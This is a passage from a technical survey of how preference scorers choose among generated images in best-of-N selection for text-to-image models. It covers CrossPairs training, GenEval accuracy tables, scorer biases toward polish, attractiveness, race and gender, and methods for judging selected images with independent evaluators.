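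But a(x) doesn't cancel in best-of-N selection, where the candidates are different images. Suppose that for the prompt "four stop signs", a sharp picture of three signs has a = 1.0 and m = −0.2, while a blurred picture of four has a = 0.2 and m = 0.3. The value of m is correctly higher for the four signs, but the three signs get the higher total score, 0.8 to 0.5. If better training widened the values of m to −0.6 and 0.7, the four signs would score higher, 0.9 to 0.4. CrossPairs can help selection in this way, but a large enough difference in looks can still outweigh a correct count.

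The fixed-image test has the opposite problem, because a scorer may tend to score one caption higher whatever the picture shows. This tendency can change the test result but doesn't affect selection, where every candidate has the same prompt.

*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* had earlier used matching and mismatched captions for the same image to train generators. Su and colleagues applied the idea to scorers. They made 37,444 CrossPairs from five existing datasets, without generating new images or hiring annotators, and mixed them with 119,765 of ImageReward's ordinary pairs.

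| Source | Images | How they made the wrong caption | Pairs | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyQA | Realistic, complex scenes | Changed the count by one | 10,318 | 6.6% |
| SpatialSense | Photographs | Reversed a relation, such as left and right | 9,712 | 6.2% |
| CLEVR | Computer-drawn geometric shapes | Swapped attributes between objects | 8,750 | 5.6% |
| VSR | Photographs | Reversed a relation | 6,664 | 4.2% |
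| ColorSwap | AI-generated images | Exchanged the colours of two objects | 2,000 | 1.3% |
| ImageReward | Generated images, two per prompt | None (human choices between images) | 119,765 | 76.2% |

Adding the CrossPairs left accuracy on human choices at 66.3% and raised the visual average from 78.4% to 85.3%, almost exactly Qwen3-2B's starting score. WhatsUp rose from 73.2% to 92.2% and CV-Bench counts from 59.0% to 71.7%. But accuracy on CV-Bench relations fell from 78.9% to 74.5%, even though two of the added datasets cover spatial relations.

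The improvement carried over to pairs of generated images. On MJ-Bench, where people had labelled which of two images fitted the prompt better, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% overall and from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting. This is better evidence for best-of-N than the fixed-image tests, because the scorer had to compare images that looked different.

Su and colleagues also trained a version on the preference pairs together with the same five datasets in ordinary question-and-answer form. Its visual average was 82.2%, so a little over half of the recovered skill came from training on this material in any form, and the rest came from converting it into pairs.

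### How much better the selected images are

Su and colleagues then used the scorers for best-of-N selection on GenEval. They generated 50 images per prompt and estimated results for smaller pools from 200 random subsets. The table gives the percentage of selected images that GenEval's automatic judge marked correct. The images came from two generators, SD-Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell, each run in a single step.

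| Scorer | SD-Turbo, N = 4 | SD-Turbo, N = 16 | SD-Turbo, N = 50 | FLUX.1-schnell, N = 4 | FLUX.1-schnell, N = 16 | FLUX.1-schnell, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.0 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 70.8 | 73.4 | 75.7 |
| ImageReward | 54.9 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 71.1 | 73.8 | 74.9 |
| PickScore | 53.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 70.1 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| HPSv2 | 52.9 | 56.0 | 57.9 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| HPSv3 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 62.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
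| VQAScore | 53.8 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 73.1 | 75.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 54.8 | 59.0 | 62.0 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| CrossPairs scorer | 55.4 | 61.0 | 64.5 | 71.8 | 75.2 | 78.1 |

At N = 50, the CrossPairs scorer leads the next best by 2.1 points on SD-Turbo and 2.4 on FLUX.1-schnell, or about a dozen of GenEval's 553 prompts. The paper's headline gain of 4.0% matches the average lead over all seven other scorers, a more favorable comparison. *ReNO* reports scores of 49% for SD-Turbo and 64% for FLUX.1-schnell without selection. Against that rough baseline, selecting with the next-best scorer gained about 12 or 13 points, and selecting with the CrossPairs scorer gained roughly a fifth more.

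The lead is small but probably real, since it appears at every pool size on both generators, although with four candidates it is within the sampling noise. Su and colleagues saw a larger lead on the generator SANA, over 80% against about 76% at N = 40. On Bagel, a stronger generator, their scorer and HPSv3 were about equal.

CLIP ranks second on FLUX.1-schnell even though it is near chance on positions. Position is only one of GenEval's six tasks, and GenEval's judge also uses CLIP to classify colours, so the judge may share some of CLIP's mistakes.

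Much of the lead comes from something other than CrossPairs. A scorer with the same network and training but no CrossPairs was only marginally worse at best-of-N, and the gap wasn't consistent across generators and pool sizes. The difference was much larger when Su and colleagues used each scorer to train the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The generator's GenEval accuracy reached 61.5% with the CrossPairs scorer, but with the other scorer it fell from about 46% to 39% between the tenth and fiftieth training steps. This is consistent with training pushing towards high scores more strongly than best-of-N selection does.

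Nobody checked by hand the images selected in these experiments, so a difference of two points could reflect errors in the automatic scoring. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, which used prompts harder than GenEval's own, GenEval's official code and a variant used in training passed only 56% to 70% of the best-of-16 images that people had judged correct.

That study also shows how much scorers could still improve. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, two automatic judges rated 41.2% of single images correct. Selecting one of 16 images raised this to 46.5% with PickScore, 47.2% with CLIPScore and 58.8% with an 8-billion-parameter VLM. A perfect scorer would have reached 75.6%, so PickScore achieved about 15% of the possible gain and the VLM about half.

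Position prompts were harder because the pool often contained no correct image. When people looked through eight images for each prompt, they found a correct one for only 52% of the prompts.

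## Scorers' preferences for certain styles and certain people

A scorer that can't distinguish three stop signs from four still ranks the candidates, so its ranking must depend on other features, such as the lighting, the finish or the faces. Researchers have found consistent preferences of this kind, but rarely by running best-of-N. Some scored fixed sets of images, while others trained a generator on the scores or used gradients to optimise the starting noise. Tests on fixed images are closest to best-of-N because both depend only on which image scores higher. Training and noise optimisation can amplify a preference much more than selection can.

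### Brightness, detail and colour

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of a picture. For each masked picture, they generated 16 fillings, and a scorer picked the best and the worst. They then trained the generator with direct preference optimisation, which makes images like the best one more likely and images like the worst one less likely. They used nine scorers and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. From example images, they concluded that HPSv2 favours bright light, dense detail and vivid colours, while PickScore favours dim light, simple compositions and muted colours.

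The follow-up study, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, had GPT-4 rate the trained generators' images on these three qualities.

| Generator | Scorer used in training | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

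The choice of scorer made a difference of 6 to 11 points on BrushNet but only about one point on FLUX.1 Fill. Training on the average ranking of several scorers gave results in between. Which scorer worked better also depended on the generator. On BrushNet, GPT-4's overall grade rose from 79.4 to 82.7 with PickScore but only to 79.9 with HPSv2. On FLUX.1 Fill, it rose from 83.9 to 84.2 with PickScore and to 84.7 with HPSv2. Yuan and colleagues explain that BrushNet's images are already vivid, so HPSv2 makes them garish, while FLUX.1 Fill's are plain and benefit from more colour. This is plausible, but it is based on two generators, and the half-point difference on FLUX.1 Fill is about as large as the uncertainty they report for such a grade.

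The evidence is stronger for HPSv2 than for PickScore. GPT-4 also rated 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training data. In HPSv2's data, the winning images beat the losing ones by 1.4 points on brightness, 3.6 on composition and 4.1 on colour. In PickScore's data, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2, which gives little reason to expect a scorer trained on it to prefer muted colours. The ratings in the table don't include the untrained generators, so they can't show whether PickScore made images duller or left them unchanged. Ma, Shui and colleagues' repeated search with PickScore even produced oversaturated pictures. It is safer to conclude that PickScore rewards vividness less than HPSv2 does.

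These are training results, but each training pair began with a choice among 16 candidates, so HPSv2 probably favours the more vivid candidates in best-of-N too, at least with BrushNet. The shift should be smaller than in training, because selection can't go beyond the most vivid candidate in the pool. One result suggests a risk in larger pools. When Shen and colleagues used HPSv2 to choose training pairs from more candidates, several automatic scorers rated the trained generator's images higher and higher, but GPT-4's grade eventually fell.

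### Requests for unpolished images

Users sometimes want a picture that is blurred, badly lit or bleak. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that scorers trained on average taste work against such requests. They tested this on fixed images, starting from 300 captions of everyday scenes. A language model rewrote each caption to ask for two to four qualities that an existing annotation guide describes as bad, such as poor lighting. Generators then made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Each scorer rated both images against the rewritten prompt, so it should usually have scored the second image higher. To check which image actually fitted that prompt better, they used a large vision-language model, whose choices agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

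| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3, despite being the largest of these models, did worse than chance. BLIP and CLIP, which have no preference training, did best, so the prompts can't have been too hard to understand. However, the reported statistics imply that the unpolished image was the right answer in nearly every pair, so a model that simply scored rough images higher would also have done well. The test is therefore stronger evidence of a preference for polish than of PickScore's or CLIP's ability to follow the prompt.

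In a second test, Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, changing as little else as possible. Given a prompt that described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The figures were 70%, 64% and 88% for HPSv2, and 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP. Polish can't explain these results, since the happy and unhappy versions came from the same picture, so HPSv3 seems to reward cheerfulness too.

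The preference for polish also appears with real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 pictures from photography sites in which blur, grain or odd exposure was probably deliberate. For each, a generator made a clean image from a description of the content alone. HPSv3 scored both images against a prompt that asked for the photographer's style. It rated the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. For pictures that imitated damaged film or used similar effects, the gap was 13.2 points.

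In best-of-N, every candidate comes from the same prompt, so the contrast is usually smaller than in these pairs. Some candidates for a "grainy, underexposed street" will still be cleaner than others, and HPSv3 would probably pick one of those, giving the user one of the images that followed the request least. Guo and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, but they did examine trained generators, including DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, DanceFlux's image fitted the request no better than its image for the ordinary caption did. Selection can't cause that kind of failure, because it doesn't change what the generator can produce.

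The main objection is that most users want attractive pictures, so a scorer that favours them is a sensible default. Blur and noise are also usually mistakes, not artistic choices. Guo and colleagues reply that, among their qualities, only a lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, and that majority taste shouldn't override a minority's explicit requests. They add that some commercial generators already handle both polished and unpolished requests well.

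The objection is persuasive for prompts that don't mention style. In Xu and colleagues' best-of-64 experiment, people preferred the selected image about 70% of the time, so a scorer's learned taste is useful for such prompts. That doesn't justify selecting against grain when a user asks for it. Requests like this may be rare enough that a scorer can fail on all of them and still do well on average.

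### Attractive faces

In the user study by Mannering and colleagues, the 47 participants tended to rank real faces higher when they found them more attractive. The evidence was strong whether they were asked about quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). They rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100 after ranking it, so their rankings may have influenced the ratings. Faces that looked more trustworthy also tended to rank higher, but the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no clear difference.

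The participants' choices could also distort a leaderboard. Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard in which attractive generated faces competed with less attractive real photographs. The generated faces led by about 124 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. Human judges may therefore approve of the face a scorer chooses because they share the scorer's bias.

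Mannering and colleagues tested the scorers on edited versions of 100 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with 40 attributes such as "young" or "wearing hat". An editing network changed each attribute separately by four random amounts, giving 16,000 images. Each scorer rated them with the caption "a photo of a face". The table gives the correlation between edit strength and score. The last two scorers are controls because they were not trained on human choices between generated images.

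| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Not in its top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | Not in its top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

PickScore and HPSv2.1 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so the contrast with CLIP suggests they learned this bias from people's choices. More specific captions usually weakened the correlation, and for ImageReward they removed it. An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also have made the picture cleaner, so Mannering and colleagues repeated the test on unedited photographs. They used HPSv3, the only preference scorer in the group whose training data includes real photographs. Its scores correlated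 with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two photograph collections. This correlation is weaker than with the edited images, but editing can't explain it.

Best-of-N chooses among generated images that differ in many ways. The most relevant figures come from Mannering and colleagues, who generated 50,000 faces with five generators and scored them against the same prompts. A separate network predicted how attractive each face was. The table shows the correlation between predicted attractiveness and score for each generator.

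| Scorer | FLUX.2 | LongCat-Image | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| HPSv3 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| PickScore | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| MPS | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

HPSv3 scores have a correlation of 0.33 with attractiveness in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. If the two are jointly normal, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 images raises attractiveness by about 0.58 standard deviations. With FLUX.2 the increase would be only 0.16. These are rough estimates, because the correlations were calculated across many prompts and could differ among candidates for a single prompt.

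Mannering and colleagues also propose a correction, which subtracts a multiple of the predicted attractiveness A from the score S:

adjusted S = S + β₀ · A + β₁

Here β₀ is normally negative, and β₁ has no effect in best-of-N because it is the same for every candidate. For each generator and scorer, they used 1,000 images to find values that changed the scores as little as possible while making them nearly independent of attractiveness, then tested the result on the other 9,000. Every correlation in the table fell to 0.11 or less. The method takes little compute, but it depends on the network that predicts attractiveness, which is itself biased and agreed with CelebA's labels only 81% of the time. They did not test whether the correction leads to better selections. The correction should also be switched off when a prompt asks for an attractive face.

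They also suggest changing how developers collect preferences. ImageReward's annotators, for example, described and graded each image before ranking it, which may have made them look more carefully.

### Overridden prompts

Mannering and colleagues also tested this preference with gradient noise optimisation. They gave three fast generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise for 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. On a scale from 0 to 1, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 received the prompt throughout, yet its score rose as the faces moved further from what the prompt requested.

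Best-of-N couldn't produce a change that large with PixArt-α. Before optimisation, predicted attractiveness had a standard deviation of 0.14 across images, so the average after optimisation was about five standard deviations above the original. If the predictions were normally distributed, choosing the most attractive of 16 candidates would raise the average only to about 0.40. Choosing by HPSv2.1 score would raise it less, because the scores don't follow attractiveness that closely. A user who asks for an unattractive face would probably get one somewhat more attractive than the generator's average.

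The optimised faces also became younger and more feminine. In a run of 300 images with HPSv2.1, a classifier's label changed from male to female for 61 faces and from female to male for only three. After Mannering and colleagues trained one generator with HPSv2.1 and another with PickScore, the faces were also younger and more attractive on average, and more of them were female. The generator trained with PickScore also turned many non-White faces into White ones.

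### Sexualisation and race under noise optimisation

Abdel Magid and colleagues applied gradient noise optimisation to prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". They took 100 steps with each of several scorers on three fast generators. A classifier then sorted the images into four levels of sexual content, and they counted every image above the lowest level. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of such images by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects, the largest increases of any scorer. Visible skin also increased 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male subjects.

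If a best-of-N pool contains more revealing images, PickScore would probably favour them. Best-of-N selection couldn't undress a person, whereas noise optimisation did in some examples.

In a second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether optimisation changes a person's apparent race when the prompt doesn't mention it. They first searched for starting noise that would give, for example, a Black female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor". They then optimised that noise for each scorer and classified the person before and after. As a neutral comparison, they optimised a measure of how well the image compresses. The table gives their figures for the share of images in each group that the classifier labelled White afterwards.

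| Scorer | Asian before (147 images) | Black before (461 images) | Latino before (78 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% |
| Compression measure | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% |

The comparison in the last row is necessary because even a measure unrelated to people changed the label of a third of the Latino images to White. Some of these starting points were evidently unstable, or the classifier was unsure about them. For Black subjects, HPS and ImageReward changed far more labels to White than the neutral measure did, while PickScore changed slightly fewer. PickScore also changed the label of 16% of the White subjects to Black, compared with 2% for the neutral measure. Switching from HPS to PickScore might therefore reduce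 a pull towards White subjects but increase the risk of sexualised images.

Gender also changed, though not always in the direction that Mannering and colleagues found. Optimising for ImageReward changed the classification of more than 39% of female subjects to male. The two studies used different scorers, and one used prompts for faces while the other used prompts for people at work, so neither establishes which gender scorers generally favour.

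### Scores for matched images

In a separate test in the same audit, Abdel Magid and colleagues used fixed images from three existing collections. The images come in matched sets, in which the person's apparent race or gender varies while the pose, setting and occupation stay roughly the same. They scored each image with a range of prompts and calculated how much of the variation in scores could be predicted from race and gender. The matching is imperfect, since images in a set can also differ in details such as earrings or facial hair.

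HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average and Asian subjects lowest. They did so even with unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so a positive stereotype can't fully explain the ranking. PickScore and CLIP showed smaller differences in the same direction. VQAScore's rankings matched a stereotype more directly, with White subjects above Black subjects for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones.

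Gender differences in the scores were largest for occupations. The scorers tended to rate male faces higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States and female faces higher for jobs that mostly women do. They still preferred male faces for many jobs with a female majority, but they didn't prefer female faces for jobs with a male majority. The differences were smaller when the picture included a uniform or workplace. A scorer may rely more on gender when little else in the image indicates the job.

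These preferences may come partly from the data used to train the scorers. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that people's recorded choices in the HPSv2 and Pick-a-Pic data favoured images of White people and showed a gender bias. The scorers trained on those data had stronger preferences than those recorded in the data. When Cai and colleagues trained a video generator on the scores, the gender that the scorer preferred made up a larger share of the people in its videos.

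### The mix of people in selected images

Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that best-of-N selection with these scorers also favors images of some demographic groups over others. They didn't run best-of-N, but the conclusion follows from the matched-image results if a generator's own candidates show similar score differences.

Suppose 20% of a generator's images for the prompt "a photo of a doctor" show a Black doctor, and the scorer rates those images half a standard deviation lower on average, with the same spread of scores in both groups. Black doctors would then appear in about 16% of the selected images with two candidates per prompt and 9% with 16 candidates. The half standard deviation is an assumption, since the audit shows the order in which scorers rank groups more clearly than the size of the gap in a real candidate pool.

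Noise optimisation can alter the face, skin or clothes in an image at each step, whereas best-of-N only chooses among finished images. Best-of-N can pass over a picture of a Black doctor, but it can't turn that doctor into a White one. Noise optimisation with HPS moved 86% of Black subjects to a White classification, but this doesn't mean that 86% of them would disappear under best-of-N. If the prompt asks for a Black doctor and every candidate shows one, selection can't change the doctor's race, though it may still favour a particular hairstyle, age or skin tone.

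The generator's own bias limits what any scorer can do. *BAFIS* (2026) tested several generators with occupation prompts and found that all favoured White faces, while the gender balance varied by generator. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared three generators and found that Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented people classified as White more than the other two did. If 5% of the doctors a generator depicts are Black, a pool of 16 images will include no Black doctors 44% of the time. Even a scorer that strongly favoured Black doctors couldn't select one from such a pool, and a scorer that disfavoured them would make them rarer among the selected images than in the generator's output.

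### Limits of the demographic classifiers

All these counts depend on software that assigns a race or gender to generated people. They can't say how they identify, so a classifier can measure only how closely they resemble a group. Abdel Magid and colleagues used photographs of real people who had reported their own race and gender. They averaged the photographs' CLIP image vectors within each of eight groups, then labeled each generated person by the closest average. This method puts everyone into one of four races and has no label for mixed or uncertain cases.

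The classifier may also share errors with the scorers, because it uses CLIP, and HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Noise optimisation could therefore move an image closer to another group's average, as measured by CLIP, without an equally large visible change. Lighting may also cause errors. Abdel Magid and colleagues tried classifying skin tone instead but found the results too sensitive to light and shade. If a scorer favours bright pictures, as HPSv2 appears to, the people in the selected images may look lighter-skinned even when the mix of people is unchanged.

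Other classifiers have similar problems. Cai and colleagues found that single vision-language models gave unstable labels or invented attributes, so they combined three models. The classifier Mannering and colleagues used labelled all 300 faces White both before and after optimisation, so that run couldn't show any movement towards White faces. Classifiers of sexual content may flag women's bodies more readily than men's, which could inflate the gap between 19 and 7 points. The measure of visible skin, which doesn't depend on that classifier, also rose more for women.

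Random errors usually make a real shift look smaller. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the Black doctors and wrongly labels 5% of the others as Black. If the true share of Black doctors fell from 20% to 9%, the measured share would fall from 22% to about 13%. Errors that depend on brightness or style are more serious, because the scorer selects for those features and so could make the racial mix appear to change when it hadn't.

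## How to test whether the selected images are better

Any automatic judge can become less reliable after selection, because selection changes the mix of images it evaluates. For example, a classifier that makes mistakes on bright pictures will make more of them if the reward model has selected for brightness. If the reward model and the judge make the same mistake, the judge will overrate the selected images.

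### Why a scorer can't grade its own choices

In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had several scorers each pick an image for the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples", then graded all the picks with ImageReward. ImageReward's own pick contained a banana but received by far the highest grade. ImageReward scored the same image both times, so the error that put it at the top of the pool also raised its grade.

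A small model shows how much this can matter. Let an image's score be its quality plus the scorer's error, and let its grade be its quality plus the judge's error. Suppose that quality and both errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that neither error depends on quality. Best-of-16 selection then raises real quality by 1.25 standard deviations, while the judge measures an average gain of

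1.25 · (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. A judge with independent errors (ρ = 0) measures the gain correctly on average, even though it is no more accurate than the scorer. If half of the error is shared (ρ = 0.5), the measured gain is 1.87. A scorer that grades its own choices has ρ = 1 and reports 2.50, twice the real gain. So a judge doesn't have to be more accurate than the scorer, but it does have to make different mistakes.

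Rawal and colleagues also measured self-grading across many prompts, with the generator Wan 2.1. Selecting with ImageReward raised the average ImageReward score from 0.33 to about 1.22, while selecting with HPSv3 raised it to about 0.65 and selecting with VQAScore to about 0.59. The gain was therefore roughly three times as large when ImageReward both selected and scored the images. The paper also reports each scorer's gain on its own scale, as 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. Those percentages aren't comparable, because the zero point of a preference score is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score, for example, would reduce 270% to 67%.

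### Pools of nearly identical images

A good scorer for looks or fidelity can also appear useless if the candidate images are too similar. Rawal and colleagues warn that when a generator's images barely differ from seed to seed, even a good scorer has few differences to judge. In one of their examples, a search method that repeatedly copied its most promising unfinished images produced eight almost identical living rooms, while independent draws for the same prompt varied in layout, lighting and furniture.

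The Vendi score measures variety by roughly counting the distinct images in a set. It is 1 when all the images are identical and equals the number of images when all are completely different. In one comparison of several search methods across three generators, methods with more varied candidate pools also produced better final images (a correlation of 0.75). This doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the methods with more varied pools also generated more candidates in the same time.

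Ties have a similar effect. When a vision-language model graded each candidate with a whole number up to 10, more than 80% of prompts ended with a tie for the top grade, and about 30% had at least 20 candidates tied. The choice among the tied candidates was random, so a weak result for such a scorer may come from its coarse scale rather than an inability to distinguish the candidates.

### A test that keeps scorers and judges apart

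In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Salil Bhatnagar used different models as scorer and judge, then compared the judges' judgments with people's. The test has 398 prompts in GenEval's style. Of these, 258 describe difficult combinations of objects in the vocabulary of GenEval's detector, such as four cakes and three chairs. The other 140 describe everyday objects outside that vocabulary, such as a crown and a sunflower. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated 32 images for each prompt.

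The main scorer, a VLM called InternVL3.5-8B, answered a single yes-or-no question about the whole prompt, as VQAScore does. An image counted as correct only if it passed two judges. One was another VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered separate questions about each object, count, colour and position. The other combined an object detector with GenEval's rules and a CLIP colour classifier. Bhatnagar fixed the scorer, the pool size of 16 and the main comparison before generating any test images, so the results could not influence these choices.

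A single random pool of 16 would add luck to the result, so Bhatnagar averaged over every pool that the 32 images could form. Rank n images by score, from highest to lowest. The image at rank j wins when it is in the pool and none of the images above it are, which happens in this share of pools:

C(n − j, N − 1) / C(n, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected accuracy is the sum of the correct images' shares. In the cups example, with four images and pools of two, the shares are 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. Scorer A ranked the one correct image second, so its expected accuracy is 33%, while Scorer B ranked it first and reaches 50%.

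The table gives the percentage of prompts with a correct image, according to the two automatic judges.

| How the image was chosen | Known objects | New objects | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, no selection | 27.2 | 67.1 | 41.2 |
| PickScore, best-of-16 | 31.7 | 73.9 | 46.5 |
| CLIPScore, best-of-16 | 33.3 | 72.7 | 47.2 |
| GenEval-based score, best-of-16 | 43.2 | – | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B, best-of-16 | 46.0 | 82.3 | 58.8 |
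| Perfect picker, best-of-16 | 67.0 | 91.4 | 75.6 |

### What the perfect picker adds

Comparing InternVL with the perfect picker separates two kinds of failure. The judges found no correct image in about 24% of pools, so no scorer could have succeeded on those. In another 17%, InternVL chose a wrong image when a correct one was available. Doubling the pool to 32 images raised InternVL's accuracy only to 60.3%. Increasing the model's size alone did little, as versions with 14 and 38 billion parameters reached 61.8% and 59.6% on pools of 16.

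Some of that 17% comes from errors by the judges. On prompts with three coloured objects, 24.7% of InternVL's picks were scored as correct, compared with 66.1% for the perfect picker. But when people checked one set of those picks, they accepted 72%, while the two judges together accepted 28%. InternVL was evidently much better at colours than the automatic test suggests.

The perfect picker is perfect only according to the two judges, so Bhatnagar also had people check its choices. They rated a single image generated without selection correct for 58.0% of prompts, and the perfect picker's choice from eight images correct for 69.8%. When people searched the same eight images, they found a correct one for 79.1% of prompts. Even a scorer that matched the two judges exactly would therefore have missed many good images.

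The searches are weaker evidence than the other human checks. For each prompt, one person looked at up to eight images in a row and stopped at the first one they judged acceptable, which gave them several chances to accept a bad image by mistake.

The study also gives some evidence on whether large pools reduce image quality, as they reduced quality in language models. With InternVL as the scorer, accuracy over all prompts was still rising at N = 32. On the new-object prompts, it peaked at N = 20 and had fallen 0.6 points by N = 32. On the hardest prompts, it rose until about N = 120 and then levelled off. Over-selection did little damage at these pool sizes, at least to correctness.

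### Why position prompts are different

About a fifth of the prompts ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another. The next table gives results for these prompts and the rest separately, again using the automatic judges. The last column gives results for a version of the same generator that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on a GenEval-based reward.

| Prompts | One image | InternVL, best-of-16 | Perfect picker, best-of-16 | One image from the RL-trained model |
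|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a position (319) | 47.5% | 63.3% | 79.9% | 65.5% |
| With a position (79) | 16.1% | 40.3% | 58.1% | 78.0% |

InternVL achieved 49% of the possible gain on prompts without a position and 58% on prompts with one, so it wasn't worse at choosing between layouts. It also separated correct from incorrect images well on position prompts, with an AUC of almost 0.9. The image pools limited the results on position prompts. People who searched eight images found a correct one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 86% of those without a position.

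The RL-trained model solved 20 prompts that the original generator missed in 128 attempts, and 13 of them specify an object's position. Generating more images helps slowly with such prompts. After 1,024 attempts, the original generator had solved ten of the 20 but had never produced a green laptop left of a pink pizza.

A comparison of scorers on prompts that specify where objects should be will show almost no difference, even if one scorer is much better. An average over mixed prompts can hide this, so the result depends partly on how many of these position prompts the test set contains.

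### When judges disagree

Bhatnagar used the RL-trained model to test the judges. For each prompt, people saw InternVL's choice from 16 images and one image from the RL-trained model, without knowing which was which. The automatic judges graded the same 796 images. The table gives the percentage of images that each judge passed, with differences calculated from unrounded figures.

| Judge | Best-of-16 | RL-trained model | Difference (points) |
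|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4 | 75.9 | −5.5 |
| Detector with rules | 59.5 | 70.4 | −10.8 |
| VLM (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 77.1 | 76.6 | +0.5 |

The detector nearly doubled the gap, and the VLM removed it. Suppose that a share h of the images is correct, and that the judge passes a share s of the correct images and f of the incorrect ones. It then reports

measured share = s · h + f · (1 − h)

If s and f are the same for both methods, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (s − f), so the judge's errors make the difference look smaller but can't enlarge or reverse it. They can do that only if s or f differs between the methods, as was the case for both judges.

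The detector judge passed 89.7% of the correct images from the RL-trained model but only 78.9% of the correct best-of-16 images. Most of the difference came from its colour check. Other researchers had trained the RL model against a similar check, so the model may have learned to produce colours that such checks recognise easily. The bias shrank but didn't disappear when Bhatnagar replaced the colour classifier with one from another source.

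The VLM judge was biased toward best-of-16 on incorrect images, passing 34.7% of them compared with 18.8% for the RL-trained model. It passed 95.0% of the correct images from both methods. InternVL had selected each best-of-16 image over 15 others, so an incorrect image could win only if InternVL missed its mistake, and a similar model is likely to miss the same mistake. If the judge had passed 18.8% of the incorrect images from both methods, the measured gap would have been about −4.2 points instead of +0.5.

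InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both contain a language model from the Qwen3 family, which could explain the shared mistakes. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, a 2026 paper by Koyama and colleagues that Bhatnagar cites, found that multimodal judges favour their own outputs and those of related models. But InternVL only selected these images; it didn't generate them. Idefics3-8B, a VLM from a different family, also passed 32.2% of the wrong best-of-16 images and 17.7% of the wrong RL images, so VLMs from different developers evidently overlook some of the same things. A Qwen judge four times as large gave similar results.

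Selection may not be the whole explanation either, because the two generators make different mistakes. People put the RL-trained model 37 points ahead on position prompts, while the VLM judge put it only 6 points ahead. If VLMs tend to accept wrong layouts, they would favour any method that often produces them. Incorrect images drawn at random from the original generator would make a cleaner comparison.

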